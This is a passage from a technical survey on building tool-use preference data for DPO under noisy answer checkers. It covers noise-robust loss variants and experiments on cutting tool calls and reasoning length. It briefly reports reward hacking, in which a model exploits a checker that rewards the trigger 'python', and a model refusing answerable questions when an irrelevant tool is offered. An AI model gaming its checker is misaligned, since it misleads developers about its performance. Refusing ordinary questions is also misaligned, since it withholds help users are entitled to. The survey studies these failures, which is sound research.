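Let $e_+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $e_-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. As before, the model is right with chance $p$ without the tool and $q$ with it. The shares that the checker marks correct are then

$$p' = e_+ + Jp, \qquad q' = e_+ + Jq, \qquad J = 1 - e_+ - e_-.$$

Suppose a hard question has $p$ = 0.2 and $q$ = 0.8, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Among tool-free responses, 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% are right and accepted, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% are wrong and accepted, so 8 of every 27 responses labelled NC are actually NW. Of the responses labelled TC, 2 of every 78 are wrong.

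A pair labelled NC over TC is inverted when the tool-free answer is wrong and the tool answer is right. That happens in 8/27 × 76/78 = 29% of such pairs. The same reasoning gives the other rates:

| p | q | NC over TC | NC over a tool answer marked wrong | TC over a tool-free answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 65% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 9% | 3% | 5% |
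| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.6% | 33% |

On the hard question with $p$ = 0.2, 89% of the inverted pairs that compare a tool response with a tool-free one rank a wrong guess above a right tool answer. These errors teach the model to guess where it most needs the tool. On easy questions, the main error is that the checker rejects a right tool-free answer, which then ranks below a tool answer. This error does less damage because NC over TC pairs outnumber TC over NW pairs on easy questions by more than six to one.

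With this checker, the pairs still favour the tool on the hard question. The net push towards answering unaided, $p'-q'+p'q'$, is −0.30, compared with −0.44 with perfect labels. But a checker that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones raises the net push to +0.10. Equally weighted pairs would then train the model to answer unaided, even though it is four times as likely to be right with the tool.

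Weighting pairs by their utility gaps doesn't remove the problem. The net push $\alpha+p-q$ becomes $\alpha+J(p-q)$, so the model learns to call the tool only when $q-p$ exceeds $\alpha/J$. With $J$ = 0.85, a tool cost of 0.2 has the same effect as a cost of 0.235 with correct labels. Errors that depend on tool use can do more harm. If a calculator is always right but the checker rejects 10% of its answers because of their format, and makes no other mistakes, the effect is the same as adding 0.1 to the tool cost.

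Reinforcement learning experiments also show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can't search for such a trigger during DPO on a fixed dataset, but it can find one if the developer samples and labels new responses after each round of training.

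### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is inverted. The simplest correction is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell described for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The best margin is then finite, at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$.

In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO, or rDPO, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

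$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels. But the correction works only on average. For a single pair with a fixed label, the push on the margin is the DPO push plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which stays constant as the margin grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs can therefore lower this loss without limit by widening their margins, whether the labels are right or wrong.

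A single global error rate fits tool-use data badly. At the first step, cDPO multiplies every pair's push by $1-2\varepsilon$ and rDPO divides it by the same number, so neither changes the balance between pairs that favour the tool and pairs that oppose it. In the hard example, about 8.6% of all pairs between a tool response and a tool-free one are inverted, which gives a cDPO margin of 2.4 for every kind of pair. Separate error rates would give 0.9 for NC over TC and 4.3 for TC over a wrong tool-free answer. Even a separate rate for each kind of pair is too coarse, because the rate also depends on the question. On the easy question in the last row of the table, the margin for NC over TC would be 4.5 rather than 0.9.

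Soft labels let the rate vary. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label $\hat p$ as an estimate of the probability that the first response is better. A developer can compute one from the samples. For 4,837 × 962, the checker marked two of the five tool-free answers correct, so $p'$ = 0.4. Solving for $p$ with the error rates above gives 0.35. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore 0.35 × 0.95 / 0.4, or about 0.84. If the three calculator answers are also right, 0.84 is the soft label for NC over TC. The same calculation gives 0.98 for 15 × 12. These estimates are rough because they come from only five or six samples, but the harder problem has the lower label, as it should.

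The soft label can replace $1-\varepsilon$ in cDPO. The 2024 paper prefers to put it inside the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

cDPO and GDPO make the same update at the first training step but differ later. At $\hat p$ = 0.5, cDPO pulls the two responses' implicit rewards together, while the pair has no effect under GDPO. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, cDPO reproduced the distribution of its training data so closely that its most likely action had a low reward, while GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. I would still consider cDPO for a category ranking, because GDPO doesn't stop the margins from growing.

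Correcting the labels of single responses before making pairs may be simpler. The developer gives a response marked correct a score of $(1-e_+)/J$ and one marked wrong a score of $-e_+/J$. With the error rates above, these scores are 1.06 and −0.12. On average, right answers then score 1 and wrong ones 0. If the squared loss with utility gaps uses these scores, its average target is again $\alpha+p-q$ for both hard and easy questions. If the checker's error rates are different for tool answers, the developer can use separate rates for them.

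Estimating the two rates requires a set of responses with trustworthy labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the share of right answers in such a set that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge's true acceptance rate for wrong answers is 10%, an estimate from 100 wrong answers has a standard error of three percentage points. The correction assumes that the rates are the same on all questions, so a developer should measure them separately on hard questions. When $J$ is near zero, the scores become huge and the correction mostly adds noise.

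### Letting the model find the wrong labels

Several recent methods estimate the reliability of each pair during training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose FA-DPO, which gives pair $i$ its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$:

$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

A small logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that a pair's label is flipped, from the two responses' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. Unlike DPO, this loss has a smaller gradient on pairs where the model being trained strongly favors the response labeled as worse. With $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.1 and a margin of −3, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.26, compared with 0.95 for DPO. When $\varepsilon_i$ exceeds one half, the gradient reverses direction.

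The team tested this on chat data, flipping labels with a probability that depended on features of the pair. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the method picked the better response in 78.9% of clean test pairs, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative method and 65.0% for DPO. The test favoured the method because the flips came from the same general kind of logistic model that the method uses. But it is the closest of these tests to tool-use data, where label errors also depend on the question and the kind of response. The kind of pair and the success rate without tools would be natural features to add.

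Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the responses are tied. They standardise the margin to $z$ by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. They then score the three possibilities as

$$\log\pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \log\pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \log\pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

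The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and the $\tau$ terms set how quickly the evidence outweighs them. A softmax turns the scores into shares, which set the mix of the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO because early margins carry little information. In an ablation, removing this delay and the gate on uncertain corrections lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%, and removing the reversed loss lowered it to 51.6%.

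Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it treats a positive but below-average margin as evidence of a reversed label. This could cause problems with category rankings. If the model learns to prefer NC over TC more slowly than it learns the other kinds of pair, PLC-DPO may discount or reverse the NC-over-TC pairs even when their labels are right.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids this by leaving the margins uncentred. Its method, RW-DPO, uses the same mixture as FA-DPO but estimates a separate weight $w_i$ for each pair in place of $1-\varepsilon_i$. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 1/2 ignores the pair, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount.

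The table compares five methods on 19,852 chat pairs with randomly flipped labels, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It shows each method's win rate (in %) against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
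| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two clearly resist random flips. They also beat DPO by about three or four points with no flips added, so some of their advantage doesn't come from resisting flips.

These win rates make RW-DPO look much better at identifying wrong labels than it is. In a simulation where only clear-cut pairs had wrong labels, it flagged 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the right ones. On the language model, it flagged only 30% to 31% of the wrong labels and 11% to 13% of the right ones. With 10% of labels flipped, about three quarters of the pairs it flagged were correctly labeled. Flagging these pairs did little damage because RW-DPO mostly reduced the weight of flagged pairs instead of reversing them.

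Errors in tool-use labels would be harder to catch than random flips. In simulations where flips depended on a feature of the pair, RW-DPO reduced the error in the learned direction only from 0.59 to 0.57, compared with 0.15 under perfect labels. At $p$ = 0.05 in the earlier table, 65% of NC over TC pairs are inverted. A model that fits those pairs will reproduce the wrong labels, and a method that relies on its predictions may then reverse the correct ones. I would use the method to flag pairs for a second check, and change labels only after that check.

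Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, limit the influence of suspicious pairs within each batch. After a warm-up, their method mixes in the reversed loss for the few pairs whose labels the model contradicts most, and it softens the highest losses. On safety data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rates (in %) were:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
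|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

Dr.DPO, another robust variant, guards against the worst plausible mix of pairs. CompassDPO has the highest score in every column, but its lead over DPO is largest when no labels are flipped, so on this measure, most of that lead can't come from handling the added errors.

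### When correctness labels overrule preferences

Correctness labels can also fix errors in other labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan et al., 2026) starts from general preference pairs, in some of which the chosen response is fluent but false. Its method, F-DPO, swaps the chosen and rejected responses when the chosen one is false and the rejected one is true. It also subtracts a large offset from the margin of every true-over-false pair. In the terms used here, this is a lexicographic rule with correctness first and the original preference second.

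For Qwen3-8B, the share of responses with noticeable factual errors was 30.2% after ordinary DPO, 28.0% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the offset alone and 8.4% with both. The offset reduced errors more than swapping did, but it makes a wrong correctness label more harmful because the mislabelled pair influences training strongly for longer. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so errors it makes consistently would not show up in the scores.

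### Errors in a ranked list

In a list, a wrong tool-free answer that the checker accepts goes straight into the top category. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* protects against errors in the order by adding a worst case to the Plackett-Luce loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{list}}(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{orders}} L_{\text{list}}.$$

The worst order sorts the responses from lowest to highest implicit reward, so the trainer doesn't have to try every order. With two responses and a model that agrees with the label, this is cDPO with $\varepsilon=\rho$.

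The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on lists of four responses and measured how well the model's rankings matched clean rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. When they moved a lower-ranked response to the top of every training list, agreement was 0.103 with the ordinary loss and 0.146 with $\rho$ = 0.05. With 40% of lists corrupted, using $\rho$ = 0.05 raised agreement only from 0.321 to 0.329, and with clean lists it lowered agreement from 0.362 to 0.347. Setting $\rho$ to 0.10 did worse than the ordinary loss in both corrupted cases. The protection is therefore small unless the labels are very bad, and the method treats all errors alike, as cDPO does.

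### Getting better labels

For arithmetic, a developer can avoid most of these errors by removing commas and spaces and comparing whole numbers exactly. Other tasks need further precautions.

One way to reduce these errors is to use several checkers and accept an answer only if all of them accept it. If two checkers each have the error rates used above and err independently, both accept only 1% of wrong answers. The share of inverted NC over TC pairs at $p$ = 0.2 then falls from 29% to 4%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models repeated 92 errors that one judging model had made on medical answers 55.8% of the time, against 27.5% expected by chance. If a second checker accepted 56% of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, the share of inverted pairs would fall only to about 20%. The other judges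 in the legal study may also have shared errors. Pairing a rule-based checker with a judge should help more, since the two tend to make different mistakes, but the pair will also reject more right answers written in an unusual form.

When checkers disagree, the developer can drop the response instead of marking it wrong, so that a false rejection doesn't create a pair. With the two independent checkers above, this rule discards 18% of wrong answers and 9.5% of right ones. The losses are probably greatest on hard questions, where checkers disagree most, so the remaining data may make those questions look easier or rarer than they are.

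Repeated sampling helps a developer recognise lucky or wrongly accepted answers. A match with the reference deserves less trust when it is the only one in eight tool-free attempts than when seven of the eight match. However, repeated sampling takes more computation, and a checker's errors often affect several responses to the same question, so all eight attempts can have the same wrong label. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

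The most direct way to avoid teaching the model to guess is to require a minimum tool-free success rate on a question before making any NC over TC pairs from it. If the developer takes eight tool-free samples and requires at least six to pass the checker, then with the error rates above, a question with $p$ = 0.2 qualifies 0.6% of the time and one with $p$ = 0.9 qualifies 92% of the time. Questions that don't qualify can still be used for all other kinds of pair.

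This requirement also sets the tool cost. Without NC over TC pairs, the first-step push on a question becomes

$$p'(1-q') - q'(1-p') = p'-q' = J(p-q),$$

which favours the tool whenever it is more accurate, at any cost. On questions that qualify, NC over TC pairs push the model towards answering unaided. For a perfect calculator and $\alpha$ = 0.2, the switch should come at $p$ = 0.8, which this checker would show as a success rate of 78%. Six out of eight is close to that.

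The rule discards many correct pairs, since 71% of the NC over TC pairs at $p$ = 0.2 had the right order. It also needs eight tool-free samples per question in addition to the tool responses. It is unreliable near the threshold, where a question with $p$ = 0.6 would still qualify about a third of the time.

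## What have experiments with such data found?

The experiments closest to the three-category ranking measure resource use by the number of tool calls, the running time of a program or the length of an answer. They all favour correct answers that use fewer resources, but they differ in which comparisons they turn into pairs and in whether a response that uses more resources can be preferred.

### Few tool calls against many

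Chen, Dong and Dou (2025), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, trained models to use a code interpreter and a search tool. In their method, Tool-Light, they first fine-tuned a model on examples of tool use, then kept only questions that the original model had answered incorrectly without tools. NC responses should therefore be rare in the data, from which the model mostly learns how many calls to make.

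The fine-tuned model answered each question several times. Some responses were independent samples, and others branched off an existing response at points where the model was least certain how to continue. After one round of DPO, the team sampled new responses from the trained model and continued with different rules:

| Round | Questions | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | easy and hard | correct, fewest calls | incorrect, more calls |
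| Later | easy | correct, few calls | incorrect, most calls |
| Later | hard | correct, longest reasoning | incorrect, shortest reasoning |

For independent samples, the first round used length instead of calls, with the shortest correct response preferred over a longer incorrect one. In the later rounds, a question counted as hard if the model gave fewer than half as many correct responses as incorrect ones.

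Every pair ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so none compares a correct answer after one call with a correct answer after three. On easy questions, the correct response always uses fewer calls, so the model can lower its loss by learning to prefer either correct answers or fewer calls. Like TC over NW in the calculator example, the reversed rule for hard questions allows the response with more calls to be preferred, provided that longer reasoning comes with more calls.

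With Qwen2.5-7B, Tool-Light averaged 58.0 over ten benchmarks, six in mathematics and four in factual questions. Tool-Star, an earlier method that applies reinforcement learning after the same fine-tuning, averaged 56.6. Tool-Light scored higher on eight of the ten, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest lead, on the AIME 2024 competition, is one problem out of 30. The main results don't include the fine-tuned model before DPO, so they don't show how much the preference pairs added.

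The team also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two later rounds | 58.0 | |
| One later round | 57.9 | −0.1 |
| Five later rounds | 54.1 | −3.9 |
| Equal amounts of data from the two sampling methods | 56.9 | −1.1 |
| Random chosen responses | 53.6 | −4.4 |
| Random rejected responses | 53.9 | −4.1 |

Random selection hurt performance most, which Chen, Dong and Dou take as evidence that pairs should contrast clearly. If random selection sometimes made an incorrect response the chosen one, much of the drop probably came from wrong labels. If the chosen responses were all correct, the number of tool calls in them mattered a lot.

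Tool-Light also had the best scores on two measures of tool use, but neither suits a ranking with NC at the top. The efficiency measure divides performance by the number of calls, so it is undefined for a response with no calls. The necessity measure is meant to detect underuse, but a method that never called a tool would get the best possible score. This is because the score rises when other methods made more calls and still failed, and falls when others made fewer calls and succeeded.

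Zeng and colleagues built pairs closer to NC over TC. They sampled 1,024 attempts at each question in the GSM8K training set, which comes to about 7.7 million attempts. The chosen responses were correct with as few calls as possible, for example none or one, and the rejected ones made far more calls on the same question. A single pass of DPO then cut the average number of calls by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model that reinforcement learning had already taught to use a Python interpreter. Average accuracy rose by about 1% and 3%. The results for the separate tests are less uniform:

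| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 86.1 | 89.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ReTool-32B | GSM8K | 87.3 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Qwen3-8B lost 10 percentage points on AIME 2024, or three problems out of 30, and gained two problems on AIME 2025. Over both years its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%, which is well within chance. But one would also expect a fall from this dataset, because all the pairs came from school arithmetic and the response with more calls was never the preferred one.

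The comparison also lacks a run without the tool. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K without a tool, calculated from another experiment in the same paper, was about 96%, higher than the 89.6% it reached with the tool after DPO. The settings apparently differed, since accuracy with the tool was also higher in that experiment (about 95%). Even so, a developer whose questions are this easy should check whether the model needs the tool at all.

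### The same goal with a numeric reward

Zeng and colleagues also reduced tool use by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correctness, Qwen2.5-7B's calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct responses. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the penalty per call was 0.025 of the difference between them. With at most 16 calls, every correct answer scored above every wrong one. The reward therefore gives the same order as a lexicographic rule with correctness first, but its tool penalty is much smaller than equally weighted pairs usually imply.

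On GSM8K and the two AIME tests, the penalty cut calls per question from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by about one point for the larger.

In another set of runs, the team varied the number of responses per question and the sampling temperature, and the 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls, about as many as with no penalty. The paper presents these runs as tests of the same reward and doesn't explain why they differ from the earlier result.

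The 82.8% for DPO and the 60.7% for the penalty don't show which method works better, because the runs used different starting models and training questions. DPO started from Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B, while the penalty runs started from other models that the team had trained from Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, ReTool-32B made 2.5 calls per question before DPO, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the penalty run made only 0.5 before the penalty. The DPO runs trained on school arithmetic, and the reinforcement learning runs used a separate set of mathematics problems.

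DPO training took about six hours, and each reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model took up to 24 hours on 64 processors. The six hours exclude the time spent generating the 7.7 million attempts used to build the pairs. Generating eight or sixteen attempts per question instead of 1,024 would take far less compute, and nothing in the paper suggests that the pairs required the larger number.

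### Fast programs and correct programs

An older experiment used almost the same structure as the three-category ranking, with speed in place of tool use. In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 solutions to each of 384 programming problems and recorded whether each solution passed its tests and how long it took to run. They kept the problems with at least two passing solutions and one failing one, which left 183 to 261 problems per model. They then trained each model on three kinds of data. One set ranked fast solutions above slow ones, another ranked passing solutions above failing ones, and the third combined the two, ranking fast correct solutions first, slow correct ones second and incorrect ones last.

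The table shows the share of single attempts that passed on new problems from the same collection, MBPP, with the median running time in microseconds in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Fast over slow | Passing over failing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 11.8 (114) | 17.1 (109) | 16.9 (118) | 16.9 (104) |
| StarCoder-3B | 16.9 (114) | 23.8 (112) | 23.9 (117) | 23.4 (104) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.4 (105) | 28.6 (109) | 30.2 (110) | 29.1 (109) |
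| CodeLlama-13B | 23.7 (118) | 33.5 (110) | 34.1 (110) | 32.8 (111) |

Gee and colleagues conclude that the combined set improves correctness and speed without being optimal at both, and they advise choosing the set that matches one's main goal. Their figures support this for correctness, where the combined set never came first, but not for speed. The combined set produced the fastest programs for both StarCoder models, and for the CodeLlama models it was within 0.3% of the set built for speed. Speed was also erratic on a second test, HumanEval, where StarCoder-1B's programs ran 54% slower after training on the combined set than before any training, so these measurements don't establish which set is best for speed.

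More surprisingly, pairs of fast over slow solutions raised correctness almost as much as pairs of passing over failing ones, even though they never compared a right answer with a wrong one. The models had no instruction training, and Gee and colleagues observed that after preference training they wrote only the essential code, without the extra function calls and comments. Learning to write a clean solution and stop may explain much of the gain from every set. For StarCoder-1B, plain fine-tuning on the fastest quarter of passing solutions did slightly better than any of the preference sets (17.9%), but for both CodeLlama models it was about five points worse than the best set.

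A gain in accuracy after training on a category ranking doesn't prove that the model learned from the correctness comparisons. A developer can test this by training a second model on the cost comparisons alone.

By default, the team drew a new random pair for each problem at the start of every epoch (one pass over the data). On StarCoder-1B, this worked better than fixed pairs in every configuration tested, with larger gains for DPO than for fine-tuning. Redrawing takes no extra work once the categories are known, and it avoids storing every pair. But these runs lasted 30 epochs on 183 problems, which gives a model plenty of time to memorise fixed pairs. Redrawing would probably help less in a run of one or two epochs. If the combined set also supplied one pair per problem in each epoch, the model trained on only about half as many comparisons of each kind, which could explain its slightly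 lower correctness.

### Length as the cost

Models that reason at length before answering can use a thousand tokens on a simple equation, which is wasteful in much the same way as tool overuse. Length is easy to count, and several teams have made preference pairs based on it.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, ranked wrong answers by length in the opposite direction from right ones. They sampled 20 responses to each question and calculated a length budget,

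$$L_{\text{budget}} = s\,\bar L_{\text{correct}} + (1-s)\,L_{\max},$$

where $s$ is the share of correct responses, $\bar L_{\text{correct}}$ their average length and $L_{\max}$ the limit of 4,096 tokens. Hard questions thus get a budget near the limit. With $\lambda = (L - L_{\text{budget}})/L_{\text{budget}}$, a response of length $L$ scores

$$\max(0.5-0.5\lambda,\; 0.1)\ \text{if correct}, \qquad \min(0.9\lambda-0.1,\; -0.1)\ \text{if incorrect}.$$

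If 15 of the 20 responses are correct and average 1,000 tokens, the budget is 1,774 tokens. A correct response then scores 0.72 at 1,000 tokens and 0.15 at 3,000, while an incorrect one scores −0.49 at 1,000 tokens and −0.10 at 3,000. If long reasoning stands for a tool call, the order from best to worst is NC, TC, TW, NW. This swaps the last two places of the four-category ranking, on the argument that a model that fails should at least have tried properly.

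The team used only pairs in which both responses were correct or both were incorrect. Each question supplied at most one pair of each kind, with the short response preferred when both were correct and the long one preferred when both were incorrect. They trained with SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and doesn't need a starting model for comparison. The table gives accuracy in %, with the average number of tokens in brackets, for two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

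| Method | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 | 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 (4,039) | 60.0 (10,603) | 94.4 (3,782) | 73.3 (10,955) |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 92.2 (3,388) | 40.0 (10,976) | 93.2 (2,044) | 56.7 (8,436) |
| Shortest over longest correct | 89.8 (1,891) | 53.3 (8,291) | 89.0 (1,107) | 36.7 (2,580) |
| Kimi k1.5 length penalty | 89.4 (1,922) | 63.3 (7,419) | 90.6 (1,190) | 43.3 (2,748) |
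| DAST | 93.6 (3,309) | 70.0 (10,804) | 95.8 (2,044) | 76.7 (7,023) |

The third row contains only the length equivalent of NC over TC. It gave the shortest answers in three of the four columns and halved the larger model's score on AIME. For the fourth row, Shen and colleagues ranked responses by a scoring rule that the Chinese company Moonshot published for its model Kimi k1.5 in 2025, then paired the highest with the lowest. The results for the larger model were similar. DAST saved fewer tokens but lost no accuracy. Its gains on AIME amount to three problems for the smaller model and one for the larger, from a single attempt at each problem.

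A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model comes close to a controlled experiment on how to draw pairs, because every version follows the same ranking:

| Pairs drawn from the ranking | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.2 | 4,039 |
| Short over long, both correct | 90.0 | 1,625 |
| Long over short, both incorrect | 94.6 | 4,759 |
| Both kinds | 93.6 | 3,309 |
| Both kinds, plus correct over incorrect | 93.2 | 3,296 |

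The average answer length ranged from 1,625 to 4,759 tokens, depending on the choice of pairs. Only about 900 of the 10,295 pairs in the full set were of the incorrect kind, but including them doubled answer length and recovered 3.6 points of accuracy. Evidently, a small share of pairs in which the longer response wins can have a large effect.

Adding pairs of correct over incorrect responses made no clear difference, and Shen and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The model may have had little left to learn on these problems, because it already answered correctly 93% of the time. Dropping such pairs from tool-use data would be rash, because TC over NW is often the only comparison there that favours a tool call.

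Many of the incorrect responses were probably correct reasoning cut off by the 4,096-token limit, since the smaller model's answers to similar problems averaged about that length when the limit was higher. If so, responses labeled "long and incorrect" were often just unfinished, and better than the label suggests, whereas a calculator call with a mistyped number is a real error. The method is also sensitive to filtering. When the team kept the pairs with the smallest differences in score, answers barely got shorter.

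*Think in Blocks* (2025) adapts these scores for a model that divides its reasoning into blocks. It makes a pair only if the scores differ by more than a threshold and the chosen response has no more blocks than the rejected one. The second condition removes every pair in which a correct response with more blocks is chosen over an incorrect one with fewer. For tool use, the same condition would remove pairs in which TC is chosen over NW.

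### Preferring the cheaper response without checking it

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses to each question and marked the shorter one as preferred regardless of correctness, so they needed no answer key. They trained two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Average response length fell by about 30% to 60%. Accuracy fluctuated during training, but the team judges that it stayed acceptable.

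Shorter responses from these models were already more likely to be correct. On MATH, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. In every combination of model and dataset, the shortest of ten responses was correct for more than 60% of questions. Preferring the shorter response therefore often meant preferring the right one. Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, while right answers became only 10% to 25% shorter.

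Tool calls don't have this property. On 4,837 × 962, with two NC responses, three TC responses and three wrong responses without a call, a rule that always prefers the tool-free response produces 15 pairs. Nine rank a wrong answer above a right one, and none does the reverse. The result for length therefore doesn't justify skipping the correctness check in tool-use data. The study also didn't test larger models or problems much harder than its training questions, which is where the other short-answer methods lost most.

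### Telling the model to use tools only when needed

An instruction in the prompt can shorten answers without any training data. In the length experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 had the same average length with "Be concise" as with DAST, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower. On AIME, the instruction lowered the same model's accuracy by 16.6 points, whereas DAST raised it by 3.4.

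The most recent test involving tools is in *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026), which presents 500 question pairs from ten fields. One question in each pair needs a tool, such as a lookup of the current weather in Paris. The other is on a related subject, but the model should know the answer, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered 98.2% of the second kind correctly without a tool. When the unneeded tool was available, the rate fell to 63.5%.

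Overuse explains only part of this fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4% but called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It often refused instead, for example by replying that it could only provide weather information.

The team then added an instruction telling the model that tools are optional, that they don't limit which questions it may answer, and that it should use a tool only when a question specifically requires it. The table shows rates in % without and with the instruction.

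| Model | Correct, tool not needed | Used a needed tool | Correct, tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 85.8 → 90.0 | 78.8 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 98.6 → 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 98.2 → 98.6 | 95.4 → 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 94.4 → 72.4 | 84.6 → 79.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 99.6 → 89.8 | 86.0 → 85.4 |
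| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 |

The instruction helped most with models that had been refusing questions or forcing them into the tool. GPT-OSS 20B had neither problem, and the instruction mainly discouraged it from making calls it needed. In earlier tests, the effect of prompts that discourage tool use also depended on the model.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the results of preference training, because the unneeded tools could not have answered the questions, whereas a calculator can always work out 235 × 48. The published results with the instruction also omit the rate of unneeded calls, so they don't show whether the instruction made the models cheaper to run. Each model answered each question once, and a Gemini model judged the answers. Still, an instruction takes minutes to try, and a developer should know what it achieves on their own model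 before building a dataset.

### Do trained models rank responses as the data do?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, scored below 60% on common datasets. They also trained three older models with DPO. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked incorrectly.

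The cause is that DPO rewards a change in relative probability, whatever the starting point. Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one under the starting model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at most

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

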